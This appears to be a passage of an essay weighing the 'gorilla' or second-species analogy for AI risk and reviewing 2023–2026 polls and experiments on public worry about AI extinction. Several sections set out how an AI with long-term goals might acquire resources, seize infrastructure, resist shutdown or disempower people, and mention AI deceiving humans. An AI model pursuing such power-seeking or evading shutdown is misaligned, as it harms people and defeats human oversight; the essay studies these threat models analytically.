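Brock complained in September 2026 that the gorilla comparison leaves this question unanswered. He wrote that it gives the listener "a picture of helplessness" without establishing which capacities would put us in that position. He thinks people who talk about "smarter" machines move from a machine that is better at a task to one that is generally smarter, then to one that can pursue a future of its own choosing, and soon to human extinction. Brock imagines a system that is exceptionally good at selling people things they don't need. Its sales would be impressive but wouldn't show that it understood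 what it was doing.

A gorilla cannot find out that a logging company has bought its forest, challenge the sale in court, warn gorillas in the next country or shoot back. People can do all of these things. The gorilla comparison, as speakers usually present it, doesn't explain how a machine would overcome these advantages, which it would have to do before people were as helpless as gorillas.

Ngo's version is less open to this criticism. He says that human intelligence gives us control by letting us coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and that AIs will eventually be better than us at the kinds of task we rely on to keep that control. This is only an outline, but a sceptic can see from it which abilities to look for.

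Brock also objects that a system can choose actions that lead to an outcome without caring about it, and that a machine that resists interruption may not fear death. Both points are true, but the argument for the risk doesn't depend on machines having feelings. Harris said his worry applied to machines "whether they're conscious or not", and a chess program can beat people without wanting to win.

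### Gorillas did not build humans

People are building the machines, whereas gorillas had no part in making humans and no influence over what humans would want. Bostrom acknowledges this difference in his book, saying that we have the advantage of making the first move. According to Hinton, Yann LeCun thinks we will always be in control because we will build AI to be obedient.

The usual answer is that people can make something without controlling its goals. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Nate Soares compared training an AI with human evolution. Our ancestors evolved a taste for sweet and fatty food, which led them to eat healthily in their environment. With modern technology, the same taste led people to invent Oreos and Doritos. Soares thinks an AI may likewise do mostly what its developers want while it is weak, but that small deviations could become large once it is more capable. Russell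 also stresses how difficult it is to specify a machine's objectives completely and correctly. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about the true objective, which he expects to make them more deferential and easier to control.

Evolution is an imperfect model for AI development. It cannot plan ahead, whereas developers can test a system, find a fault and train it again. They may also miss faults, or train the system to hide them. The most important question in the argument is how well developers will find and fix faults, and the history of gorillas provides no evidence about it.

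Hinton's one example of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one is a baby, which gets its mother to look after it because she can't bear the sound of its crying. He adds that it took a lot of evolution to produce this arrangement, and he doesn't know whether people can produce a similar one with machines. To explain what is at stake, he uses a comparison that doesn't depend on intelligence. A tiger cub is cute and cuddly, but its owner had better be sure that it will never want to kill them when it grows up.

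### Where drives come from

Humans and gorillas need land to feed themselves, and evolution gave both the drive to compete for it. A machine's aims come from training and might not include gaining territory or power. Cegłowski mentions a former roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, whose intelligence didn't make him want to run the world and who did little except lie around playing *World of Warcraft*.

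The AI researcher Connor Leahy replied to this kind of doubt in another episode of Clearer Thinking. He said that resources, energy, greater intelligence and knowledge of its surroundings will be useful to a system whatever its goal is. A very intelligent system will therefore tend to disempower anyone in its way, even if it doesn't hate them. No company would sell an AI that behaved like the lazy roommate, because it would keep training the system until it did some work.

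Leahy's reply is strong only for some goals. Seizing a power station might help a machine a lot if its goal is to maximise a company's profits over the next century, but would gain it almost nothing if its only goal is to translate a letter. So the danger depends on whether developers build machines with large, long-term goals, deliberately or by accident.

Even for a machine with such goals, dealing with people might be easier than removing them. A common objection is that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues that ants could do useful work for us. She estimates that a colony of a million eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost $3 if they accept sugar. For perhaps $5 a day, they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. We don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it. An AI could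 talk to us, so that obstacle would not arise.

But ants can do many things that we can't, and Grace accepts that AI may eventually do everything that humans do. Horses are a less comforting comparison than her ants. People could communicate with horses well enough to put millions of them to work, but then engines did the work better. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960.

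### Possible or likely

Ngo spells out what the second species argument needs if it is to support a prediction:

- People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
- These AIs will act autonomously and pursue large-scale, long-term goals.
- By default, those goals will conflict with what people want.
- Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future.

The gorilla comparison shows only that a species can lose control of its future to a more capable one, even if it is physically stronger and the other species doesn't hate it. Adding ants, chickens and chimpanzees makes the point more vivid but hardly strengthens it, because humans are the dominant species in every case.

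The gorilla comparison is little help in estimating how likely the risk is. Suppose someone gives each of the four claims a 70% chance, assuming that the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If the comparison makes this person certain of the last claim, the figure rises to 0.7³, or 34%. Most of the remaining doubt is about what people will build and how well they can train it.

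### Side effects

Harris told his audience that we don't stand on a peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it. He called this the crucial insight and said it made our intuitions about risk so unreliable. His reasoning is close to the four-step explanation. To correct those intuitions, he described a "spectrum of intelligence" that includes a chicken, "you and me" and the mathematician John von Neumann, and said it very likely extends much further than we imagine.

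Animal comparisons still place intelligence on a single line, but they move humans from the top to somewhere in the middle. They encourage people to think of AI as a creature either below or above us. A system that proves famous theorems but fails at simple tasks fits neither description.

The ant comparison can also make the danger harder to believe. Harris suspected that many of his listeners would find his scenario far-fetched. An ant has about 250,000 neurons, and a human has roughly 340,000 times as many. A listener who can't believe that any machine could be that far above us may dismiss the whole argument. But humans have only 2.6 times as many neurons as gorillas, which have about 33 billion, and gorillas still depend on us. Neuron counts are a crude measure of intelligence, but they suggest that a gap far smaller than the one between humans and ants can make one species dependent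 on another.

Conitzer doubts that many researchers working on controlling AI have in mind a gap as large as the one between ants and humans. Some may expect machines to become only a little more intelligent than we are, although he finds this implausible given how recently humans appeared. He thinks it more realistic to worry about an AI that is vastly superior to us in some ways and inferior in others. Such a system might rapidly release an organism that kills everyone, even if it could not develop a new scientific theory or keep itself running for more than a year. Someone can therefore reject the ant comparison as science fiction and still have good reason to worry about AI.

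Harris also said his listeners might stay calm because "death by science fiction" is fun to think about, while famine isn't. He admitted that he couldn't summon an appropriate emotional response either, even though he was giving the talk. Harris had already corrected his own picture of the intelligence scale, which suggests that a mistaken picture isn't the only thing keeping people calm.

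## What surveys and experiments show about public views

### Where people place AI

In July 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 1,110 adult US citizens whether AI can currently think better or worse than various people. Of those asked, 33% said it thinks better than the average person, 29% said worse, and 25% said about the same. The table gives AI's net score (the percentage who said "better" minus the percentage who said "worse") in several comparisons.

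| Compared with | Net score for AI |
|---|---|
| Toddler | +45 |
| Elementary school student | +40 |
| High school student | +27 |
| Average person | +4 |
| Computer programmer | +2 |
| College professor | +1 |
| Neil deGrasse Tyson, an astrophysicist | −4 |

This order fits the third of the four steps, in which people measure machines on the same line as humans. But YouGov supplied that line by asking about "thinking" as if it were one thing. When it asked about kinds of thinking separately, people's ratings of AI varied. 44% put AI ahead of humans on questions that require factual knowledge and 18% put it behind, while 25% put it ahead on questions that require creativity and 37% put it behind.

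Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that people exaggerate the distance between ordinary and brilliant humans, but the poll suggests otherwise. In it, 29% said that AI thinks worse than the average person, and 29% said that it thinks worse than a professor. If people placed professors well above the average person, the 25% who thought AI was level with the average person should also have said that it thinks worse than a professor, which would have raised the second figure to about 54%.

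Most professors are less intelligent than Einstein, though, and some people may have been expressing their opinion of professors. They seem to have done this with politicians: 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump, 51% said it thinks better than Joe Biden, and supporters of each party were much more likely to rank AI above the other party than above their own.

None of YouGov's comparisons goes above the human range. Someone who thinks AI is better than a professor may think it is only slightly better, and may or may not believe that a later system could be thousands of times better. The poll therefore doesn't test the second and fourth steps, which are about how much room there is above the best humans.

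YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026), a single question from November, asks about a slightly higher level of ability: solving problems that the best human mathematicians can't. AI had already solved several by then, so a person who follows the news could say yes and still expect machines to stay only slightly ahead of humans.

In an earlier poll, YouGov came closer to asking how far AI could go. In August 2025 it asked 1,122 adult citizens how AI compares with people who do various tasks professionally, and how it will compare in a decade. One possible answer was "much better than people".

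| Task | Better now | Better in a decade | Much better in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 57% | 29% |
| Creating software | 29% | 44% | 18% |
| Scientific research | 24% | 34% | 11% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 32% | 12% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 23% | 9% |
| Conducting therapy | 11% | 16% | 6% |

YouGov asked people how AI would compare with humans at 22 tasks within ten years. A superintelligence would be much better than humans at nearly all of them. Translation had the largest share of respondents who expected AI to be much better, at 29%. For complex ethical decisions, 4% expected AI to be much better and 58% expected it to be worse.

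People might give these answers because they believe there is little room above human ability, but they could also have other reasons. Someone who expects enormous progress, but only after 2035, would also avoid "much better". So would someone who thinks a therapist or a judge needs feelings, as most Americans in the survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues did.

### When people expect superhuman AI

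Seven weeks after that poll, a survey for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, had very different results. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% of 2,000 American adults expected superhuman AI within five years. The survey defined superhuman AI as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, which is very close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

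The two results are hard to reconcile. An AI that significantly exceeds the best humans at almost everything would surely do research better than professional scientists, yet only 34% of YouGov's respondents expected AI to do so within ten years. The samples were different, but sampling error can't account for a gap this large.

The wording probably accounts for much of the difference between the two surveys. Before answering, people in the Institute's survey read a description of superhuman AI, which is included in the full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The description said that companies including Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers thought AI could go from expert level to superhuman within months or even weeks. YouGov's respondents saw only a list of tasks.

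I suspect that many people have no settled view on how capable AI will become, and form one from what the pollster has just told them. If so, the YouGov figures are the better guide to what people assume when nobody has described superintelligence to them.

Few people thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, although they had just read in the description that many researchers expected this. They may have underestimated how fast a self-reinforcing process would move, as exponential growth bias would predict, or doubted that it would happen.

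But few of them thought superhuman AI was impossible. Two thirds (67%) expected someone to develop it, while 23% thought governments or the limits of technology would prevent it.

This expectation is not new. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that in a 2018 survey, the American public gave a 54% chance that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human within ten years. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults and estimated that 67% of the population thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. Only 15% thought it was not at all likely. These figures make it hard to argue that most people see Einstein as the upper limit of intelligence, though "more intelligent than people" could still mean only slightly more intelligent.

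### How worried people are

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September 2026, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Earlier that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

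A late-September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers.

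Earlier polls had found less concern about survival. A 2023 YouGov poll cited by Rethink Priorities found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. In another YouGov poll, from March 2025 and cited by the Future of Life Institute, the figure was 37%. Quinnipiac asked a milder question, so its higher figure does not show that concern doubled in eighteen months. Something can threaten human survival without ending the human race, and it is easy to agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival.

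Small changes in wording can greatly change how people answer a survey about AI. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and only 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities left out this description, and 48% did. Its survey also offered more answer options for degrees of good and harm, which may have drawn people away from the neutral answer.

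The news probably raised concern as well. Quinnipiac carried out its poll after warnings about rogue AI agents, and Ortutay and Sanders note that even the leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But when Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, 53% said more harm, little changed from March. If the news made people more afraid for human survival, it doesn't seem to have changed their overall opinion of AI.

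### Worry without superintelligence

Most people in the autumn polls were worried about superintelligence. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, that most people are unworried because they place the best humans at the top of the scale of intelligence. They might still be making that mistake, because someone can fear for human survival without imagining anything much cleverer than a person.

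Ron Theusch, a truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press, brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". The robots in that film are strong and hard to kill, but people outwit them. Someone who fears AI because of the film may be picturing a ruthless soldier rather than a superior mind.

People can also fear what other people will do with AI. Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 40% must have been concerned without choosing autonomous AI as the greater worry. An AI no cleverer than a good biologist could frighten them if it helped a terrorist make a weapon. But many people fear both, and the question made them choose.

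A more modest version of the explanation is that people do worry, but only a little, because they don't grasp how far AI could surpass them. Some evidence suggests that the worry was shallow, at least before 2026. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, 72% said they worried little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. When people had to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war.

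The same survey suggests that belief in a human ceiling on intelligence wasn't the main reason most people weren't very worried. 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, and 72% worried little or not at all, so at least 39% of adults must have done both.

Rethink Priorities also found that worry about AI was most strongly linked to expecting it to do more harm than good, less strongly to expecting it to cause extinction within fifty years, and least strongly to expecting it to become more intelligent than people. Women were more sceptical than men that AI would surpass human intelligence, but more in favour of pausing AI research. The oldest adults were also more sceptical than the young, and supported a pause the most.

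This is some evidence against the view that doubts about superintelligence keep people calm. But expected harm is a very general measure, so it would probably predict worry better than any single belief about the future.

The Future of Life Institute's survey provides some evidence for the explanation. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how well they knew what AI can already do. Among the highest scorers, 77% expected superhuman AI to be developed, compared with 54% of the lowest scorers. Human extinction was rated as a good reason not to develop it by 79% of the highest scorers and 48% of the lowest. So the group that was more likely to expect superhuman AI was also more concerned about it.

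However, the quiz included questions about whether AI can deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so a high score partly measures how much someone has heard about the dangers. Self-described experts and frequent AI users had views closer to those of the low scorers.

### Why some people doubt the risk

In 2023 hundreds of scientists and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, about 31% of the sample disagreed with the statement. Researchers asked them to explain why and sorted their comments into themes. One comment could count towards several themes.

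| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will control AI | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear is science fiction | 3% |

None of these themes is the claim that intelligence can't go far beyond the human level. The closest is that AI can't cause harm, which people typically supported by arguing that AI would lack sentience or emotions. But people often don't state assumptions they have never questioned. The many who wrote only that AI wouldn't cause extinction may have been relying on this one, as may the person who couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably and concluded that "we're not close to this".

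A simpler explanation for some of the doubt is that people think the danger is far off. One person pointed out that 39 years had passed since their 1984 research paper on how AI would destroy humanity. Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people saw no reason to worry about AI now because it isn't dangerous now. They may have assumed that there would be plenty of time to respond. This belief in slow progress was a less plausible explanation of public views by late 2025, when half of the Future of Life Institute's respondents expected superhuman AI within five years.

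Distrust of the companies that build AI doesn't make most people dismiss the risk. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and almost the same share were concerned about human survival. Some people may still doubt the warnings because of that distrust. If an executive says that his product may soon be powerful enough to end the world, a listener might take it as advertising. But distrust may also increase concern, since a dangerous machine is more frightening when it is controlled by people one doesn't trust. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 20% of adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, compared with 30% of those who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact.

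Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) are campaigners who want the public to demand AI regulation. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they ask why warnings about extinction haven't produced a mass movement, and they give three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death and become defensive when they get one, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers that have no connection to their own lives.

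In October 2025, a study tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk ranked last of the six themes, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

Because respondents have to choose, the method measures only how the messages compare. A person who found all 18 convincing would still have to call some the least compelling. The method also doesn't measure belief, since someone can be sure that AI might kill everyone and still be more likely to sign a petition about their child's school.

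The ranking doesn't fit well with the idea that people avoid thoughts of death, because weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and messages about them did better than messages about existential risk. People have a familiar picture of what such weapons would do, but not of what would happen in an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar point about the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which influenced opinion on nuclear weapons. Its viewers had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War.

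I think the lack of a concrete picture is the most promising of these rival explanations. It would explain why so many people accept that AI will become more intelligent than us but don't worry much about it. Someone who can't imagine how a cleverer machine would kill anyone won't worry much more if they learn that it could be cleverer still. This is close to Brock's complaint that calling machines "smarter" leaves out what they could do to us. But nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the success of the messages about jobs could just reflect the cost of living.

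Some people have thought about the argument and disagree with it. The largest group in Rethink Priorities' table said that climate change, war or pandemics mattered more, not that the risk was zero. The statement mentioned two of those, which made this reply more likely. Someone who gives AI a 3% chance of causing extinction this century, and thinks that climate change is already killing people, can reasonably want governments to deal with climate change first.

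Experts' estimates also make it hard to attribute doubt about the risk to a lack of imagination. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5%, and an average of 16%, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When AI Impacts put a similar question to about 500 Americans, the median was 11% and the average 24%. If ordinary people underestimated the risk because they had a cruder picture of intelligence than researchers do, their answers should have been lower.

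The public's estimates are rough. People gave noticeably lower answers when they chose from a row of buttons than when they typed a number or moved a slider. One reader of the AI Impacts results doubted that people meant their answers, arguing that the world would look quite different if the typical person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction.

### What happens when people hear the arguments

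The AI Impacts figures come from *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, which describes four small polls meant to find out which arguments for AI risk persuade people. The polls had about 570 participants in total. Each person estimated the probability of disaster, read one of ten arguments or a "control" argument, rated how compelling it was, and then gave a second estimate. The control was presented as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only point was that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

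In the main poll, 65% of people gave the same probability after reading the argument, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. Without the control, an irrelevant argument about music, the average rose by about 1.3%. The control was among the three worst of the eleven arguments at raising people's estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling, so it is hard to put much trust in those ratings.

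In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. So people who read the case for AI risk alongside counterarguments, as they usually do in a newspaper, may end up less worried than before.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human activity going out of control, for example because AI provides catastrophic tools or makes everything happen too fast. The second species argument, which underlies the gorilla comparison, ranked in the middle, along with other arguments about hostile or superior agents. The argument from expert opinion ranked last. It told people that experts see a substantial chance of extinction, such as 5%, which anyone who had started at 20% might well have found reassuring.

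With about 45 people per argument, this ranking could easily be due to chance, and AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy. Still, the poll suggests that any one paragraph rarely changes anyone's mind by much.

Much larger studies have found a clearer effect. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, people then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely such outcomes were and how great their impact would be. In the third, they rated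 capability, likelihood and impact.

Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, or about 7% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the effect was weaker and could have been chance.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly studied whether talk of extinction distracts people from present-day harms, and they found no consistent evidence that it does. In all groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. But they rated the two about equal in impact if they occurred, which is strange when the comparison is between harms like biased software and the end of humanity. People may not have been picturing extinction when they answered, or most of them may have chosen a high number for anything bad.

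The experiments show that reading headlines about AI can change how dangerous people think it is, even if nothing corrects their view of intelligence. The headlines mentioned the danger outright, so the experiments can't show whether correcting that view would have the same effect. In the first experiment, headlines about existential risk also raised ratings of immediate harms, so people may have become more alarmed about AI in general.

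A live event seems to change people's views more, at least among those who choose to attend. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a short talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, put counterarguments to him in a conversation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%.

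The change in the median overstates the shift, because people chose from seven wide ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The largest changes were among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

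The study had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer they think he wants. The speaker was also one of the paper's two authors. Only about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys. They had all chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their starting estimate was ten times the researchers' median. The pattern among newcomers is still interesting because they began with much the same estimates as everyone else. But the talk and conversation lasted nearly fifty minutes and covered the whole case for risk, so we can't tell which part persuaded them.

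One other experiment came close to testing the effect of describing a mind far more intelligent than ours. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a Clearer Thinking study that asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI. Superintelligence came 13th, below job losses, scams and autonomous weapons, although people were still more than "somewhat concerned" about it on average. Half of the participants saw only a one-sentence definition of each problem, while the other half also read a longer description.

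The long description of superintelligence describes a hypothetical AI that beats the greatest human mathematician, psychologist and investor at their own work. It then describes a billion copies of that AI, each doing a thousand hours' worth of human research every minute, and gives reasons why such a system might take over the planet's resources and end all life.

Across all 16 problems, people who read the long descriptions rated their concern 0.14 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that more detail makes no meaningful difference. I am more cautious, because a study with 200 people in each group has only an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.28 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

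The result is also an average across topics ranging from deepfakes to AI romance, with no separate figure for superintelligence. Both groups read about a mind far above the human level, since even the short definition described an AI that "drastically surpasses human cognitive abilities across all domains". The two descriptions differed in how vivid they were.

No published study appears to have measured how far people think intelligence can extend beyond the smartest human and compared their answers with how worried they are about AI. Nor does any appear to have changed this belief without also mentioning danger. Either study would be cheap by the standards of these surveys. For the first, a pollster could show people a line with a mouse, an average person and Einstein marked on it, ask them to mark the cleverest machine anyone could ever build, and then ask the Quinnipiac question about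 human survival.

An experiment could test whether a corrected picture changes how much people worry. If the effect were as large as the headlines' effect on ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's first study, and answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.2, around 300 people in each group would usually be enough to detect it.
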